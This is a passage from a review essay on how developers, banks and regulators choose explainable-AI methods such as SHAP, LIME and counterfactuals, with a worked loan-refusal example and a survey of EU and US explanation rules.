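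Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, cite a 2023 study that applied the bank and found some of its questions hard to tell apart. They also describe in symbols what goes wrong when people choose badly. A person's uncertainty is

ω = (x, y, φ)

where x is the input, y is the model's output and φ is the gap in the person's understanding, including why they want to close it. E is the set of available methods, and E*(ω) is the subset that would close this particular gap. The *selection problem* occurs when the chosen method ê is not in that subset:

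ê ∉ E*(ω)

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know how to get one next time. A bar chart of SHAP values from the bank may be correct and still not help them.

Vlases and Morrison argue that users think in ordinary language, while most software requires them to name a technique. They propose using a language model to translate between the two. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies a user's question about a medical image and calls one of four explanation techniques. They have not yet compared this router with simply showing users the four techniques. They also call for studies of whether users choose as badly as Vlases and Morrison assume.

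The router's only input is the person's words. Someone who asks "Why was I refused?" may want to contest the decision or to reapply, and each goal needs a different explanation. A follow-up question could establish which one the person has, as Vlases and Morrison suggest. Routing also doesn't settle the hardest choices, which are between methods that answer the same question. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both answer "how much did each feature contribute?", but they divided the first applicant's 5 points differently.

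A decision tree is a simpler aid, because the developer reaches a method by answering a fixed series of questions. *Post-hoc vs ante-hoc explanations* (Retzlaff, Angerschmid and colleagues, 2024) offers one that covers six methods and reports interviews with five data scientists. Anyone can retrace the path through such a tree, which is harder with a language model's choice. But five interviews can't establish that people who use the tree choose better.

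Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou (2023), in *Clash of the Explainers*, go further in showing the reasons for a choice. Their system starts with a profile of the person who needs the explanation and facts about each method. It treats each possible choice as an argument that other arguments can attack, and accepts a choice once every attack on it has failed. In the loan case, one objection to a SHAP chart would be that the applicant wants to know what to change. An objection to a counterfactual would be that the search may suggest becoming younger, which the developer could rebut by answering that the search keeps age fixed. The bank could file these arguments for an auditor. Methnani and colleagues work through an example about house prices but have not tested the system on people, and they assume that the profile is accurate.

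Another option is to show several explanations and let users pick. *IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) presents an interface that offers LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals, with separate views for five groups of users, and evaluates it through interviews. The tailored views should help, but users must still choose, and they may not know which explanation answers their question.

### Scoring methods for each audience

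If several audiences need explanations of one model, a developer can score the methods for each audience. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that blocks suspicious card payments at a European bank. The model has 250 trees and uses 87 features, and it has 200 milliseconds to score and explain a payment.

The procedure starts by rating every method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Three formulas combine the ratings:

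compliance = 0.6·auditability + 0.4·traceability

user = 0.6·comprehensibility + 0.4·actionability

developer = 0.5·fidelity + 0.4·ease of debugging + 0.1·efficiency

The system blocks payments before a human looks at them, so the procedure multiplies the compliance score by 1.15 and the user score by 1.10, with a cap of 5. In the total, the compliance and user scores each have a weight of 0.4, and the developer score has a weight of 0.2.

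| Method | Compliance | User | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from a surrogate tree | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | 3.90 |
| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.90 | 3.86 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| LIME | 2.76 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 |
| Similar past cases | 2.30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 |

(Mestre and colleagues print 4.70 for SHAP's developer score, but their formula gives 4.90. The order stays the same.)

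They recommend using SHAP for every payment because it is fast, counterfactuals for disputed payments, and a new set of surrogate rules each week for auditors. Giving each audience its own explanation is sensible and probably the most useful part of the exercise.

The totals deserve less trust because the ratings come from the literature and the researchers' judgement, not from measurements on this model, and all five totals lie within 0.4 of each other. Rating SHAP's comprehensibility 4 instead of 3 would raise its total to 4.13 and put it first. Mestre and colleagues stress that an earlier application, to employees leaving their jobs, led to the same combination. But both applications used the same formulas and largely the same ratings, so the agreement is weak evidence that the explanations work.

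### Letting software search

Automatic selectors replace such ratings with measurements. Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, introduce a program called AutoXAI that works as follows:

1. The developer supplies the data and the model, picks a question from Liao's bank and a form of explanation, and gives each desired quality a weight.
2. The program keeps the methods and the quality scores that fit.
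3. For each method, it tries some settings, scores the explanations and uses the results to propose better settings.
4. It returns a ranking of methods with their settings.

The quantity it maximises is

total = (1/c) · Σ weight · scaled score

where c is the number of qualities. Cugny and colleagues tried it on a neural network that predicts the course of diabetes from ten features. In their scenario, a data scientist and a physician gave faithfulness a weight of 2, stability 1 and brevity 0.5. LIME with a single feature came first. The last column below shows what happens to the same explanations if the weight for brevity is 0.4.

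| Features LIME shows | Stability | Faithfulness | Brevity | Total | Total with brevity at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 | 0.978 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 | 0.958 |

The winning explanation is the least faithful of the three, even though faithfulness had the largest weight. If brevity had a slightly smaller weight, the explanation with three features would win instead. Few physicians could say whether their weight for brevity should be 0.5 or 0.4. Cugny and colleagues don't treat the ranking as final, and suggest that the physician look at explanations of several lengths.

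Their second diabetes dataset gives developers a good reason to search. On the first dataset KernelSHAP was far behind LIME, with a best listed total of −0.287, but on the second it scored 1.282 to LIME's 1.412. A developer who relied on a published ranking would have missed that change. Shortcuts also make the search practical. For LIME, they cut the time needed to compute the stability score from 488 seconds to about 1.2, with little change in the score.

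*PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) requires even less from the developer. The software detects the model's type, looks up the applicable methods in a table, and tunes each method's settings to maximise one faithfulness score. For liver scans it found 14 applicable methods, and for most of them, tuning moved more of the attribution onto the liver. For a model of kidney injury, the top features matched markers doctors already know. Both tests compare explanations with what experts expect, so a plausible explanation would do well even if the model relied on something else. In a survey of 31 developers and researchers, satisfaction with the recommendations averaged 4.13 out of 5, but this doesn't show that the recommendations were right.

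The lookup table would also limit the bank's choices. It lists only LIME and KernelSHAP for tabular data, so a developer with a tree ensemble would not learn about TreeSHAP from it.

A deeper problem is that a search inherits the faults of the score it optimises. The credit example shows how. Suppose a program tunes λ, the weight factor in the simplified version of LIME, to get the lowest infidelity for the first applicant, who scored 5. The best λ then depends on what the test removes:

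| What the test removes | Best λ | Income | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| income alone or years alone | approaching 0 | approaching 5 | approaching 3 |
| income alone, years alone or both, equally often | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| always both | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Each search finds the true optimum of its own score. The developer no longer has to choose λ, but whoever wrote the test has in effect chosen it. The search also makes the choice harder to notice, because the result is labelled "optimised".

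Automatic search is therefore most useful after the developer has decided what question to answer and chosen a test that matches it. A second test, not used in the search, can then show whether the selected method is good or only scores well on the first test.

### Choosing for one refused loan

A new applicant has values of 0.8 for income, 0.5 for years in the job and 0.8 for neighbourhood wealth. The applicant's score is 2·0.8 + 3·0.8·0.5² = 2.2. The bank refuses the loan because it approves only scores of 4 or more.

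**Audience.** *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) divides the people who need explanations into developers, operators such as bankers, validators such as auditors, and people affected by decisions. It describes customers as having little technical knowledge and wanting to understand or contest a decision. The explanation here is for the applicant, so it has to make sense without a chart of attributions.

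The applicant asks what would have to change for the bank to approve the loan. An attribution answers this poorly and can suggest the wrong change. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 1.9 for income and 0.3 for years. A loan officer who read these as advice might tell the applicant to earn more, but even the highest possible income would give a score of only 2.75, which is too low for approval.

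A counterfactual search needs only the model's outputs, so the developer can use it whether the bank owns the model or buys scores from a vendor. If the bank owns the model, the developer should query the deployed version rather than a copy fitted to past scores, because the copy may respond differently to a change in the inputs.

The data table has three columns: income, years and neighbourhood wealth. The developer lets the search increase income and years but not lower them, and keeps neighbourhood wealth fixed because getting a raise doesn't move a person to another neighbourhood.

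**Candidates.** Anchors would describe conditions that keep the refusal in place, and LIME would give slopes near the applicant. Neither answers the question directly. The model-recovery rule might favour gradients for someone who wanted the model's local formula, but this applicant doesn't. That leaves counterfactuals. Trying every combination in steps of 0.05 takes 5 incomes × 11 values for years = 55 queries, or 11 seconds if a vendor's model needs a fifth of a second for each. Three of the results are:

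| Income | Years in the job | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 4.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.85 | 4.17 |

The options are faithful to the model because the search has already run the model on each one, but they also have to be useful. If a value of 1 stands for ten years in the job, the first option means staying for another five years, and the bank will probably have retrained its model by then. The developer may have to tell the applicant that this bank is unlikely to lend to them soon. Before sending the explanation, the developer could ask a few people without technical training what they would do after reading it.

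The developer should also test the search on a model for which one option is known to fail. The model f*, which adds 10·(x3 − x1), gives this applicant the same current score of 2.2. But under f* the third option, the raise, would score about 2.17, because income would rise while neighbourhood wealth stayed the same. If the search still recommended the raise, it would have a fault, such as changing neighbourhood wealth together with income without reporting it.

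**Record.** To reproduce the explanation later, the bank needs to keep:

- the applicant's data in the form the model received it
- the versions of the model and the explanation software
- the cut-off, the features that the search could change, and the step size
- the options it found and the results of the checks
- the question, and the reason for rejecting other methods

The record should also include the number of samples and the random seed if the method uses sampling, and the baseline if it uses one. Legal requirements may determine some of these choices in advance.

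Other people ask different questions about the same refusal, and the method changes with them:

| Who asks | Question | Method to try | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Why did this applicant score less than one we approved? | Shapley values with the approved applicant as the baseline | do the values sum to the gap? |
| Auditor | Does neighbourhood wealth affect any score? | look for it in the model, or change it alone for many applicants | does the test catch a model that does use it? |
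| Developer | Where does the model make mistakes? | SHAP values of the errors | does the plot reveal a fault planted on purpose? |

Suppose the loan officer uses the approved applicant who scored 5 as the baseline. The Shapley values are then −0.775 for income and −2.025 for years, which sum to the gap of −2.8. Years now account for 72% of the shortfall, whereas income accounted for 86% of the points with the zero baseline. The right baseline depends on what the officer wants to know.

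In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) used a process built around the people who need explanations of goodwill decisions in the car industry. The process included checks of faithfulness and stability.

### Using a model that people can read

The bank could avoid much of this work with an interpretable model. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* quotes the core of her argument, which is that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.

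This objection is strong against a surrogate presented as a stand-in for the whole model, but weaker against narrow statements. "With 1.00 for years in the job and everything else unchanged, the bank would have approved the loan" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it is exactly true. Rudin also objects that a heat map shows which parts of the input a network uses but not how it uses them. That objection applies even to a perfectly faithful map.

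Developers usually keep a black-box model for its accuracy. In *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023) cite other researchers' principle that models become less explainable as they become more accurate, but point out that those researchers didn't examine where it might fail. For tabular data, the accuracy lost by using a simpler model can be small. In Thackshanaramana's comparison, the logistic regression's average accuracy was at most four percentage points below that of the tree ensembles. However, that study was designed to compare explanations, and it included only one simple model. A four-point gap would also mean 400 more wrong decisions in every 10,000, which a bank might well refuse to accept.

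To find out whether a readable model would be less accurate, the bank can train one on its own data and compare it with the black box on applicants not used to train either model. If the readable model were just as accurate, it would be hard to justify keeping the black box.

People who use interpretable models seem happy with them. Besides the 34 people in their main results, Moshkovitz and colleagues heard from nine who used only interpretable models. Seven of the nine said the models had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34. Both groups are small, and the nine may have had easier problems. Three of the nine also said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

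Their difficulty makes sense, because being able to read a model doesn't answer every question about it. The credit formula f* is short, and anyone who saw it written out would notice the odd term at once and could work out what any change would do to the score. But to divide the score among the features, they would still have to choose a baseline and a rule.

In medical imaging, the most accurate model may be a network that nobody can interpret. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can still help in such cases. It cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw heat maps along with the AI's output. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output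 would change with its input. The article adds that doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on them anyway.

The experiments provide better support than the comparison with doctors. If human explanations are also unreliable, that is a reason to check them as well as the model's. The article concedes that an insincere justification is a poor guide to action. Its example is a manager who rejects a proposal and blames the budget, though more money would not change the decision. A plausible but false reason is likewise a poor guide for an applicant.

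The article also reports contrary results: in one study, explanations with no real information produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones, and in another, teams of people and AI sometimes did worse with explanations than without. To reduce blind reliance, the article suggests making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The lung experiment compared a black box with and without heat maps, so it doesn't show that either version is better than a readable model.

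For language models, few readable alternatives exist. Madsen and colleagues tested whether building named concepts into a model makes it weaker as it grows. They trained models of different sizes, with and without a layer of concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer weakened the models slightly, but this effect did not grow with scale, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately. The layer takes up 4% of the parameters in their 8-billion-parameter model, and they extrapolate that this share will fall below 1% in the largest models. A bank that needs a language model today could try their model, but it would still need post-hoc methods to find out why a particular concept was active.

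## Do laws and regulators narrow the choice?

A bank that refuses a loan may be legally required to tell the applicant why. The main EU and US rules set a goal for that explanation, such as being intelligible or giving the real reasons, but none requires SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals or any other method.

### The EU right to "meaningful information"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading judgment on its meaning.

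A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The company later gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. But that score showed very good credit standing, so the explanation seemed to contradict the refusal. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought she should receive her data, the formula and her value for each factor. So that she could check these, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

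The Court of Justice held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step meets that standard. A company must explain the process even if it is complex. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result.

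The Court allowed this approach, which is close to a counterfactual explanation, but did not require it. The words "actually applied" may matter more to a developer, because they seem to rule out explaining a surrogate that behaves differently from the real model. But the Court did not discuss surrogates or how faithful an explanation has to be.

A company can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

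### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right could cover a refusal by a loan officer who relied on a model's score.

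Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to explanation. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that the GDPR right takes precedence where it applies. BEUC argues that the Court's reading of the GDPR should also guide Article 86, and asks for official guidelines. It wants explanations to help people recognise and complain about breaches of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight, which a counterfactual alone could not reveal.

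It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, did not move Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk until 2 December 2027. So the right may already formally apply, even though the rules that define which systems it covers do not apply yet. The more natural reading is probably that people can't use the right until December 2027, but the amendment doesn't settle this. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* reports a similar gap for the duty to register high-risk systems.

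Some applicants may have to wait longer. The amended Act covers a private company's high-risk system that was in use before the new date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. On that wording, a bank that kept its old scoring model could remain exempt from Article 86, though it would still have to explain fully automated decisions under the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

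US lenders must give specific principal reasons when they refuse credit, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The circular required specific reasons even from lenders that used artificial intelligence, according to Mitchell Sandler's *Monthly Fintech 5 Newsletter* (2025). According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender could not excuse a failure to comply by calling its technology too complicated or opaque to understand.

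The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with another on the use of sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal "is not necessarily final", according to the notice quoted in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) by the law firm Venable. The duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Another law firm, Mitchell Sandler, did not consider the circular's ideas new.

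The official commentary on Regulation B is more specific about method than the EU rules. It doesn't require any one way of choosing the reasons, but it describes two acceptable ones. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The two baselines can lead to different reasons.

The rows below are for the refused applicant with an income of 0.8 and 0.5 for years in the job. The first uses the four kinds of past applicant as the baseline, and the second uses someone who narrowly passed, with an income of 1 and 0.85 for years.

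| Comparison | Shapley value, income | Shapley value, years |
|---|---|---|
| All past applicants | +0.94 | −0.49 |
| Someone who narrowly passed | −0.69 | −1.28 |

Only years in the job counts against the applicant in the first comparison, but both features do in the second, so the bank could list one reason or two. The commentary's approach suits scorecards that add up points for each factor, but the credit formula multiplies income by years, so the bank also has to choose how to divide the shared points.

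### What financial supervisors and standards bodies add

Banks also have to satisfy supervisors that they understand their own models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues examined this problem in a paper published in September 2025 by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. They reviewed model risk guidelines from five countries and found that only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. Most imply it, for example by expecting directors to understand the models well enough to challenge them.

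Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five faults in existing explanation techniques:

- An explanation may not match the model's actual decision.
- A small change in the input can change the explanation drastically.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- No universally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

They also note the irony that, under the guidelines, explainability matters most for the models that lack it, because models that are hard to explain tend to get a higher risk rating, which brings stricter requirements.

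They suggest that supervisors could require interpretable models for critical decisions, or at least sufficiently informative explanation techniques. Banks might have to use several techniques and justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. A model that fell slightly short of the explainability standard could still be allowed if it performed clearly and significantly better than simpler models. The bank would then need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme situations. When banks calculate the capital they must hold, supervisors could limit complex models to certain kinds of risk or set a stricter minimum for the results.

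These proposals have no legal force, and the paper gives only its authors' views, not those of the Bank for International Settlements or the international standard-setters. Using several techniques would help a supervisor who saw all the results, but a bank that had to report only one result would have more explanations to choose from.

Insurance supervisors have gone further and named example methods. A 2025 paper from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, quoted by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, suggests that insurers could pair complex AI with tools "such as Shapley values or LIME" while recognising their limits. In a sample message from the association, driving history accounts for 40% of the influence on a customer's premium, vehicle type for 30% and location for 20%. Such percentages depend on the baseline, which the message omits.

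There are also published technical standards, such as the ISO/IEC specification, which covers many kinds of explanation. The US standards institute NIST published four principles in 2021. One is that an explanation should be faithful, meaning that it correctly reflects how the system reached its output, but the principle doesn't specify which method achieves this.

The EU is still preparing standards for the AI Act. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. These standards mainly concern the requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter from Article 86. They may affect what a vendor has to tell the bank but are unlikely to settle what the bank has to tell an applicant.

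### When the bank prefers one answer

The law usually leaves the choice of method to the company that has to explain itself, and that company may have a reason to prefer one answer. Suppose the bank's model ignores income and uses neighbourhood wealth in its place:

2·x3 + 3·x3·x2²

The bank would probably rather not admit this to an applicant with no income from the poorest neighbourhood, whose years in the job are 1. The applicant's score is 0, compared with an average of 1.75. The two versions of the Shapley value explain the shortfall like this:

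| Version | Income | Years | Neighbourhood wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +0.375 | −2.125 |
| Conditional | −1 | +0.25 | −1 |

If the bank chooses the conditional version, it can present low income as a joint main reason, even though the model does not use income. Researchers use both versions, so the bank could defend its choice by citing published work.

A counterfactual can be just as convenient. With this model too, the bank could truthfully tell the refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if years had been 1. The Court of Justice said this kind of statement could be sufficient, but the applicant would not learn from it that the model used neighbourhood wealth.

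*Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for achieving the law's transparency goals when the people producing and using them have opposing aims, and that other measures would often work better. When a developer is looking for errors in a model, the person producing the explanation and the person using it both want the truth about the model. But a bank and a refused applicant may have opposing aims. The bank controls the model, the explanation method and its settings, while the applicant usually sees only the result. Complex models have no single true explanation to compare that result with, so the applicant can't easily show that the bank chose badly.

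The argument applies even to honest banks, because staff who try several methods may sincerely prefer the one that makes their model look sensible. It is weaker for counterfactuals, which anyone who can query the model can check, but even a true counterfactual can leave out what the applicant most needs to know.

A dishonest company could also change its model to make the explanations misleading. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Both methods test the model on unrealistic inputs that they create. The model is trained to detect these inputs and give unbiased results for them, while it continues to discriminate against real people.

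In the bank's data, for example, income always equals neighbourhood wealth. A model could give everyone over 60 a score of 0 when those two values match, and otherwise use the original credit formula, which ignores age. If a version of LIME adds random noise to every feature, the two values will almost never match in the altered copies. Nearly all the copies then get their scores from the original formula, so age gets an attribution close to zero.

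### Would disclosure or an audit solve this?

Regulators could require companies to disclose the method and its settings. This would help most if the bank had to choose them in advance and use them for every applicant, because it could no longer pick the most flattering explanation for each one. An expert who learned that the bank used conditional Shapley values would also know to ask for the marginal ones, but the applicant probably wouldn't. The bank could also still choose the method that made its model look best overall.

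Disclosure would not expose the model that hides its treatment of people over 60, because the bank could describe its LIME settings honestly and still get a misleading result. An independent auditor who could query the model would have a much better chance. If the auditor changed only a real applicant's age from 61 to 59, income and neighbourhood wealth would stay equal, so the score would jump from 0 to its normal value. A more elaborate model might detect that change, for example by comparing age with date of birth. The auditor should therefore also compare real applicants over and under 60 who have similar incomes and years in the job, which requires no altered inputs.

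The auditor, not the bank, has to choose the tests. The auditor also has to rerun past applications to check that the bank has supplied the model that made its decisions.

Independent audits therefore address much of the worry about manipulation, but they also support part of Bordt and colleagues' argument, because an auditor with this much access can test the model directly and has little need for LIME or SHAP. The applicant still needs an explanation, and the auditor can check whether it is true and whether it leaves out anything important.

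Getting that access may be difficult. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that vendors may be reluctant to explain how their models work. They cite a UK survey in which half of the financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. Under the GDPR, a court or data protection authority can examine information that a vendor wants to keep secret, but this can take years. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an Austrian court ruled in the customer's favour in October 2019. She was still trying to enforce that ruling more than five years later, when the Court of Justice gave its judgment.
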